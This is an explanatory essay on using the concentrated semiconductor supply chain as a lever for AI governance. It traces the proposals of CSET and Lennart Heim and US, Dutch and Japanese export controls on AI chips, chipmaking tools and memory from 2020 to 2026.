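# Using the concentration of the semiconductor supply chain as a lever for AI governance

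## 2021: a supply chain held by a few companies, and the question it raised

Compute governance is the attempt to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence by tracking, allocating or restricting compute. Compute means both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. A leading AI model needs many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, and a few firms, led by Nvidia, design them. A government with authority over any of these companies can in principle decide who gets advanced chips.

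In January 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, mapped this supply chain and proposed using it to limit what China could build. That October Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer trying out AI policy research, suggested that the same concentration might help govern AI more widely. A year later the US government began using it against China's chip and AI industries through export controls. Since then, people have confused the question of whether those controls held back Chinese AI with the separate question of whether a concentrated supply chain helps anyone govern AI developers in general, including American ones.

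### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's B200 is a typical data-centre AI chip, and its route to the customer shows where the supply chain depends on a few companies. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a CSET brief that mapped the chain, estimates that a single chip often goes through more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 or more times.

Nvidia's engineers start with electronic design automation (EDA) software, since nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. US companies, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence, had 96% of that market in 2019. A newcomer would need the cooperation of chip factories as well as good programmers, because the software works from a process design kit, a model of one factory's manufacturing process that the factory has to provide. But software is easy to copy, and Khan (2021) warned in *Securing Semiconductor Supply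 Chains*, the companion policy brief, that piracy could undo controls on design tools already on customers' computers.

Concentration has weakened most in chip design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs, the processors on which much of AI runs, above 90%, but that figure leaves out AI chips that are not GPUs. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than any other company, which Epoch AI credits to its TPUs. Broadcom also plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026). A buyer that Nvidia turns away may therefore soon be able to go elsewhere, but the US government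 can still cut a buyer off from most suppliers, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American.

Nvidia owns no factory. It sends the finished design to TSMC, a foundry, which makes chips that other firms design. TSMC's factories, or fabs, build up each chip in dozens of layers. To pattern a layer, a lithography machine shines light through a plate carrying the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. It produces about forty a year, at more than $200 million each, according to *The Geography of Compute*, an essay on how the industry became so concentrated. The older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), puts a layer of liquid under the lens and has two main suppliers, ASML and Japan's Nikon. EUV lithography is the hardest step to replace. It took decades and billions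 of dollars to develop, and Khan estimated in 2021 that China would need at least ten years to produce a commercial EUV machine and might never manage it.

TSMC's position has strengthened since then. It took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares combine old and new chips, so they understate TSMC's lead in advanced ones. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers being more advanced. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of foundry output at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung made the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that TSMC has the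 vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 nanometres.

An advanced fab costs around $10 billion and takes several years to set up, according to Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022). Money alone does not guarantee success. Intel had led the world in chip manufacturing for a generation, but around 2015 it had problems with its 10-nanometre process and was stuck on the previous one for years, partly because it had put off buying EUV machines.

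A fast processor is little use if data reaches it slowly, so an AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor. Three companies supply it. SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); the shares total 101%, presumably because of rounding. The order among the three can change quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix by the third quarter, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*. This was partly because signal problems with SK hynix's newest memory delayed its volume production until that quarter. If even the leading supplier can have such delays, a new entrant would need a long time to catch up. HBM also accounts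 for most of the spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

TSMC then joins processor and memory on a shared base, using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In 2021 Khan and colleagues had described assembly and packaging as the part of production with the lowest barriers to entry, and as a Chinese strength. That was fair for ordinary chips, but ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough connections for a modern AI chip. By late 2024 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC expanded during 2025 and the shortage eased within about a year, so capacity can grow quickly, at least at the company that already knows the method. Packaging became a chokepoint because the product changed,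 which shows that a list of chokepoints can soon go out of date.

The chokepoints also differ in how much they are used for products other than AI. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 those four designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the processor silicon itself. A restriction on HBM or CoWoS would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while one on advanced fabrication would also affect many other products.

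### Chokepoints and Khan's decision tree

Khan, Mann and Peterson attributed 39% of the chip industry's added value to US firms, 53% to firms from allied countries and regions, and 6% to Chinese firms. They defined chokepoints as items that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies make. In practice, these were the items for which they rated China's abilities as low or close to nil.

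An input can be a chokepoint under this definition even if several companies make it. Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings, come from firms in Japan, the United States and South Korea, and they qualify because China was so weak at making them. Design software also qualifies, though it accounts for only 1.5% of the industry's value added. CSET's concept describes one group of countries' hold over another country, so anyone who uses it for a different purpose has to check that it still fits.

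Khan's policy brief arranged the possible controls in a decision tree. It recommended that governments first slow the construction of advanced Chinese fabs by refusing licences for the tools by default. The first priority was lithography, both EUV and immersion DUV, which required Dutch and Japanese cooperation. If the Dutch would not join, the United States and Japan could block other equipment, such as advanced etching and inspection tools. If all three countries joined, they could block all of this equipment, and the United States could more easily ask the other two to make sacrifices because it would be making some too. Governments could also restrict photoresists, photomasks (the patterned plates) and design software for Chinese fabs.

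China's chip designers rely on foreign software and licensed designs, but Khan argued that governments should restrict these only if the first approach failed or proved politically impossible. Khan wanted those controls kept narrow because American firms would also lose business. If either approach worked, China would keep importing its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could choose which Chinese users to refuse.

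The brief also compares cutoffs for restricting chipmaking tools. Without tools for 16 nanometres and below, the chips China could make at home would cost about five times as much to use as 5-nanometre chips, then the best available. With a cutoff of 5 nanometres, they would cost less than twice as much, too small a difference to matter much. Khan thought a cutoff of 16 or 28 nanometres would be the most sustainable.

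Khan recommended much looser controls on the chips themselves. Exports would be barred to the Chinese state, supercomputing organisations, human-rights violators and collaborators of the Chinese military, but otherwise "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". The reasoning was as much economic as ethical. If China did not build a fab, someone else would build it to meet the same world demand and buy much the same equipment, so toolmakers would lose little in the long run. Chip designers who lost their Chinese customers would have no such replacement buyers. Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on US and allied chips, compared with $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies to the industry, and Khan wanted that spending to keep supporting American and allied firms. The US rule of October 2022 followed the advice to block tools but dropped much of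 the advice to keep selling chips.

Khan also made a proposal specifically for AI governance. Sellers would report who was buying AI chips in countries of concern, which types, and how many. The United States and its allies could then cut off military users and anyone whose careless AI development might start a race to the bottom on safety. Cutting off careless developers is the first proposed use of the chip supply chain for AI safety in these briefs, though it still applies only to buyers abroad.

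### Heim's three reasons

Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) took the idea slightly further. The four-part series came out of roughly 300 hours of work in a Stanford research programme, where one of his two mentors was a CSET researcher. Most of the series is about how compute drives AI progress, and a short section in the third part covers governance.

Heim gave three reasons why compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. It takes up physical space, with supercomputer centres the size of a football field; it uses a great deal of energy, and water for cooling; and its supply chain is highly concentrated, which "could enable monitoring and governance". The first two reasons make a large computer easy to find. The third is the most important because it is the only one that bears on who could stop someone from building such a computer, but Heim cited Khan for it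 and did not develop it further.

Heim reported, based on conversations with people in AI governance, that they agreed more on the goal for compute than on the goals for other inputs. The goal was to keep compute away from less cautious developers, but there was no agreement on the policies for doing so. In a footnote, Heim guessed that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly, which they later did, and that they might eventually classify it legally as a weapon.

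The series ends with a list of research questions, which Heim called "not a research agenda". Heim wrote that CSET was already doing most of the work in the area and that its publications could probably answer the questions. Judging by the third part, Heim was mainly interested in measurement: how much of the growth in training compute came from better hardware and how much from bigger budgets, what economic models of the chip industry could add, and where researchers could get data when developers so rarely published how much compute a model used. CSET was well placed to help with these questions, but its two supply-chain briefs did not show whether a lever for use on China would also work on a careless developer in California.

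### Three uses, and what they need

Sastry, Heim and colleagues tried to fill that gap in 2024. They identified four properties that make compute useful for governance. Large clusters of chips are detectable, owners can exclude others from using their chips, chips can be counted, and few companies supply them. In their comparison, compute scored high on all four properties, while data and algorithms scored high on none. They proposed using compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement.

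Visibility means knowing who has the capacity to build advanced AI. One proposal is an international registry, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and auditors could trace missing ones. The registry depends heavily on a concentrated supply chain, because it works only if nobody can make "ghost chips" outside it. The proposal relies on the difficulty of building advanced fabs to prevent this.

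Allocation means steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. A government might, for instance, subsidise computing time for AI systems that defend networks against attack, so that the defences arrive before the dangerous applications. Concentration matters much less for subsidies like this, because any government with a budget can rent computing time for a favoured project, however many companies sell it. It matters again when the aim is to deny compute to a country, because, according to the paper, a handful of countries can determine which others receive any at all.

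One of their examples of enforcement is a physical limit on the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so chips that could connect only in small groups would cap the size of a training run. A few chip designers would have to build in the limit, and the scheme would fail if a new designer left it out.

The paper concedes that its authors disagreed about which of these mechanisms would be desirable, and that some still need basic research. It also acknowledges several limits and risks. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a dangerous ability may fall below any fixed threshold. Some specialised models, in biology or for military use, may be dangerous even with little compute. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, which leaves small deployments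 and stolen models largely outside these controls. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle or to build a separate supply chain. A registry or monitoring scheme would collect commercial secrets, threaten privacy and give whoever ran it considerable power. The main safeguard the paper proposes is to regulate only industrial-scale computing.

### Governable by whom?

The concentration of the chip supply chain gives leverage only to states with jurisdiction over the suppliers. ASML's monopoly gives no power to a regulator in Brazil or to the United Nations, but it does to the Dutch government, which in 2019 decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. The United States also has leverage, because every advanced fab relies on American tools. A US rule of 2020 required licences for chips made for the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world with US equipment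 or software, and TSMC complied. Whether these states use their leverage for AI safety, for military advantage or to protect an industry depends on their politics, and nothing in the supply chain pushes them towards safety. The chokepoints add little legal power over developers inside the United States, since Congress could regulate those companies directly, but they can provide information and a way to stop a developer who ignores the law.

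Some products are also harder to control than others, even when few companies sell them. Khan thought chipmaking tools were unlikely to be diverted because they fill rooms and break easily, and the manufacturer usually helps install them. Chips, by contrast, are small and numerous, and their users do not even need to possess them. Khan gave the example of a Chinese firm that sets up an American shell company and rents computing time from a US cloud provider. So the case for governing through concentration is strongest for lithography and weaker for products closer to AI developers, the people AI governance is meant to reach.

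Competition lawyers see the same concentration as a problem. Belfield and Hua argued that antitrust authorities had neglected compute, where barriers to entry are high and a few firms hold great market power. Supply-chain sources in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) support this concern, saying that TSMC has become increasingly open about its bargaining power. If regulators gave TSMC or Nvidia real competitors, a chip registry would have to track more companies, and a hardware limit would need more of them to agree. Antitrust and AI governance can also conflict quite directly. Belfield and Hua warned that a badly drafted agreement among chipmakers on security features could shut out new entrants, but such an agreement is practical precisely because there are so few chipmakers.

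A war over Taiwan would cut the world's supply of advanced chips to almost nothing. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of such a war at about $10 trillion in the first year, close to 10% of world output. Governments therefore have good reason to want chip production to be less concentrated. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $52 billion to bring production home, and TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, though the project ran years late and far over budget. The European Union relaxed its state-aid rules to allow similar subsidies.

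These subsidies threaten the lever less than antitrust might. A TSMC plant in Arizona still belongs to TSMC, still needs ASML's machines, and is subject to US law. Khan recommended combining subsidies with export controls so that production would spread only among allies. The lever would stop working if a full set of suppliers emerged outside that group, and using it encourages people to look for such suppliers. Khan saw early signs of this in 2021, before the large controls existed. Some American toolmakers had begun moving their supply chains abroad in response to US rules, and RISC-V, a consortium for open-source chip designs, was leaving the United States because it expected more such rules.

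## October 2022 to January 2025: the US turns chokepoints into export controls

Before 2022 the United States had used the chip chokepoints against China in two ways, one through Dutch law and the other through its own. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government refused to let ASML ship EUV machines to China. US officials had also looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. American export law covers a foreign-made product if American parts make up enough of its value, usually more than 25%, but the Commerce Department found that ASML's machine fell short, Reuters reported in January 2020.

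Huawei designed its own phone and network chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. The finished chips contained hardly any American parts, so the content test did not cover them either. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, based its controls instead on how TSMC made the chips. It used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment. BIS tightened the rule that August, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

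### How the foreign direct product rule works

The 2020 version applied only to Huawei and its affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of October 2022, contains a broader version for AI chips going to anyone in China. Suppose a Chinese firm orders such a chip from TSMC. TSMC needs an American licence if three things are true:

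1. The chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list.
2. It is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is.
3. TSMC knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the chip is going to China.

Every advanced fab uses American tools, so practically every chip made in one has a link to US technology. US law then treats the chip much as if it had been exported from the United States, even when it is made abroad and sold to a foreign buyer.

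The rule also covers chip designs leaving China. A Chinese company that designs an advanced AI chip with American software needs a US licence to send the production files from Shanghai to a foundry in Taiwan. BIS justified this by citing earlier chips that Chinese companies had designed and then diverted to the military.

Enforcing the rule depends on what the US can withhold. TSMC complies because it needs American machines, spare parts and customers. The Chinese foundry SMIC also uses American machines, so its advanced chips may well legally fall under the rule, but the US cannot make SMIC apply for a licence to sell to a Chinese customer. The knowledge requirement is another weakness, because a front company can place an order and hide the real customer. The rule also doesn't cover the rented computing that Khan had warned about.

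US export controls could in principle apply to ASML, the Dutch toolmaker. The company develops the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the US government could argue that the machines are products of US technology. The government did not make that argument in October 2022. The new provisions covered chips, computers and parts for supercomputers, while lithography machines from the Netherlands were still governed largely by Dutch law.

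### October 2022: chips, tools and people

The chip part of the rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS said it would refuse most applications. The rule also restricted less powerful chips bound for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system delivering at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision (or 200 at 32-bit) within 41,600 cubic feet. It extended the licence requirement to many more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a US blacklist. BIS explained that supercomputer parts are often made outside the United States with US technology, so ordinary controls would miss them.

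The part on chipmaking tools added a list of machines, mostly for depositing thin layers of material on a wafer, a field in which American companies are strong. More importantly, it required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that the seller knew was going to an advanced Chinese fab. A fab counted as advanced if it made processors at 16/14 nanometres or below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, or DRAM (computers' working memory) at 18 nanometres or below. The US reviewed licence applications case by case for fabs in China owned by companies from the United States and friendly countries.

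The third part applied to people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over what "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, do to support weapons programmes. It announced that helping an advanced Chinese fab could count as such support, even if the helper cannot tell what the chips are for. An American engineer therefore needs a licence to service a machine in that fab, even a Dutch machine with no American content. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. One commenter pointed out that engineers could give up their citizenship. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its revision of the rules a year later, that it "highly discourages" this and has no authority over immigration.

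BIS said it wanted to limit China's use of AI and supercomputers for nuclear weapons, military planning, intelligence and surveillance. It argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell a harmless buyer from a dangerous one. If so, Khan's advice to sell chips to some Chinese buyers and not others could not have worked. BIS instead restricted chips by performance, whoever the customer was. For fabs, it set a 16-nanometre cutoff, one of the two Khan had favoured. BIS did not list careless AI developers among its concerns, though Khan and Heim had both wanted to keep them away from compute.

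Khan had also wanted to start with lithography, but the United States acted alone and then tried to get the Netherlands and Japan to join.

### The A100, the A800 and the H20

BIS measured a chip by the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. It later named this total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying by bit length allows a fair comparison between precisions, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. BIS gave the example of a chip that reaches the limit of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

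The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020 until 2022, was just over the threshold. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its 8-bit figure of 624 trillion gives the same result. Nvidia also advertises doubled figures for matrices with many zeros, but the rule does not count those.

In 2022, however, a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100's links run at exactly that speed, so by November 2022 Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS had apparently hoped that slower links would make a chip unsuitable for training, but developers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less. Nvidia also made a version of its newer H100 for China with slower links, the H800, which had a TPP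 of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

BIS conceded in October 2023 that some chips outside its controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI. It dropped the link-speed test (The National Law Review, 2023), so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. That change alone would have given manufacturers a reason to split one large chip into several small ones, so BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. If an A100 were split into three equal chips, each would still need a licence, because it would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density as the original, about 6.0.

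Below the strictest tier, BIS created a second tier for chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. It covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could export these chips to China if they notified BIS 25 days ahead and BIS did not object. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to fall outside both tiers. That is nearly twice the size of an A100, and would make the chip expensive for its performance.

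Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the export-control thresholds. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Performance density | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
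|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Below the line | Free to export |

The H20 is a much weaker processor than the A100, but its links are faster, because BIS no longer measured them, and its memory delivers data about twice as fast. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on processing, so the H20 was better at it than one would expect from its TPP. The rule was written around training, so it still allowed the sale of a chip that was good for running models.

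BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from avoiding its controls abroad, where they had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries and used data centres. The 2023 rule required licences for exports to dozens more countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam, though BIS would generally approve them unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule left open how to treat rented computing, and BIS asked cloud providers for comments on rules that would require them to verify their customers' identities.

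### Why the Netherlands and Japan followed

After October 2022, American toolmakers lost much of their advanced business in China, while ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could mostly keep selling there. This hurt the American companies and threatened to make the controls pointless. The usual forum for a common control list, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it was not a practical place to negotiate such controls after the invasion of Ukraine. The US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, which each then had to write into its own law.

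Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, from cleaning machines to lithography. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, from the model NXT:2000i upwards, and some deposition equipment. Neither set of rules named China. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other undesirable uses, to avoid strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. American pressure clearly mattered too. If the two governments had refused, Washington could have extended the foreign direct product rule to cover their companies. By adopting their own rules, they kept control of licensing decisions.

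The Dutch rule came almost eleven months after the American one, and ASML already held licences that let it keep shipping the newly restricted models until the end of 2023. When companies complained that the October 2022 rule had come too suddenly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts. The allied delay gave them longer than that. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Some of those sales filled a backlog of older orders, and many of the machines were for ordinary chips, but Chinese buyers also got immersion machines that can make advanced ones.

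Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained outside the Dutch rules, although a fab can make advanced chips with them by exposing each layer several times. In October 2023 BIS published a second rule, on tools, which lowered the allowed share of American content in such machines from 25% to zero if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, so a single American part was enough to bring a machine under US controls. The rule exempted any country that controlled the same machines itself, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of the two models.

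### December 2024: memory and more tools

By 2024 China's own AI chips were becoming a bigger concern, and they needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM for the first time. It set the limit at a memory bandwidth of two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, low enough to cover every kind of HBM then in production. Two of the three suppliers are South Korean, so the control depended on the foreign direct product rule to reach them.

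HBM already packaged with a processor was subject to the rules for that processor. Samsung could therefore no longer freely sell HBM to a Chinese chipmaker, but Nvidia could still sell China an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of it. This made more sense as a way to hold back Chinese chipmakers than as a way to limit how much AI China could run.

The same rule controlled 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Two more foreign direct product rules extended the controls to tools made abroad. BIS exempted exports from countries that already had comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not exports from South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore, where American toolmakers have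 factories.

The stated purpose of the controls had also widened. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) summarized their aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. In 2022, BIS had described its target as military and repressive uses.

### January 2025: foundries and data centres

The weakness in the knowledge requirement became public in October 2024, when the analysis firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to presume that any processor they made at 16/14 nanometres or below was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could set the presumption aside if BIS trusted the designer,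 or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an A100 has 54 billion). The transistor count is a crude measure, but a packaging company can check it without knowing who the final customer is.

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Earlier rules had tried to keep chips away from China, but the framework set terms for AI data centres almost everywhere. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that it required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. BIS made exceptions depending on where the buyer was based and how much it trusted the buyer.

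Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips without a limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) still required buyers there to certify that, without the bureau's agreement, they would not pass the chips on or rent them to companies from outside the group for training the most powerful closed models. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was therefore not quite right to say that "no restrictions" applied to these allies. The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal.

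Most other countries got a quota of 790 million TPP, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, which is the figure the White House used. A government could double its country's quota by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with those of the US. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips, such as those from universities and hospitals, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

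Companies that wanted more could apply for trusted status. This let a company based outside the 18 allies, but not in a country of concern such as China, buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could build around the world with a single approval, but could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside that group. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The White House described the aim as "keeping frontier training at home".

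Trusted status came with security conditions. Operators had to protect their data centres against intruders and hackers, vet staff, limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers and report regularly on their chips. Three of the conditions were demanding enough that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies a year, instead of 120 days, to comply. The same three applied to anyone who used an exception for allied companies to store certain model weights in other countries. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. The rule restricted exports of weights from closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not from models whose developers had published the weights.

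BIS again used the foreign direct product rule to control weights produced abroad, this time treating a data centre as a kind of factory. If a company trained such a model in Malaysia on chips under US control, the weights counted as a product of those chips, and exporting them required a US licence. The legal argument first applied to etching machines in a Taiwanese fab now covered the finished AI model.

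The bargain depended on buyers having no better source of chips. Nvidia publicly attacked the framework on the day it came out, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness and push other countries towards alternative technology. That argument was barely tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to begin, that it would rescind the rule.

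The framework is still the closest the United States has come to using chip supply to govern AI developers outside China. It would have required cloud companies, American as well as foreign, to accept conditions in order to build abroad. But those conditions covered theft and diversion and did not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities. The framework would also have had very little effect on a developer that trained and ran its models entirely inside the United States.

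## From January 2025: controls loosened, evaded and tightened again

The Trump administration took eighteen months to replace the Diffusion framework it had rejected. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the repeal mainly on the grounds that the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule. On the same day, it warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

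BIS did not formally remove the framework until November 2026, which left some older requirements in doubt. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes how the half-finished repeal made this requirement ambiguous. For a year, a seller could therefore have argued that it needed no licence to ship to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the requirement was older than the Diffusion rule and still applied.

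### The H20 and China's rare earths

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the 2023 thresholds had ignored. In a stock-exchange filing, Nvidia (2025) reported the government's reason, which was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and its results included a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

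China has its own chokepoint because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. On 4 April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them. Within two months, some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines because they could not get magnets.

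In July the US government said it would let sales of the H20 to China resume, although in April it had treated the chip as a risk because it could be used in supercomputers. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to the trade talks over magnets. He also argued that selling China less than the best chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

Commerce began issuing the licences in August, DW reported, and in return Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. Trump had asked for 20% and called the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune (2025). The deal was legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also weakened the security argument for the controls, because the payment does not reduce any danger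 the chips pose in Chinese hands.

The two governments clashed again that autumn. In late September BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule: foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China would decide case by case on licences for use in chips at 14 nanometres or below. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, and both sides suspended their new rules for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). China kept its April licensing system in place. The US had suspended an export control under pressure from a supplier of raw materials, a risk that Khan did not have to address in the 2021 plan for allied controls.

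China was also discouraging its companies from buying chips that Washington had allowed them to buy. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the Financial Times reported.

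### The H200, approved in Washington and held up in Beijing

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences, and it now considered each application individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, just fits. The seller has to certify that:

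- exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
- shipments to China and Macau will total no more than half of what it ships to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application lists remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.

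BIS said it aimed to preserve American leadership in AI, and the cap reflects that aim by limiting China's purchases relative to America's. China could therefore buy more whenever American companies did. The testing condition also brought chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

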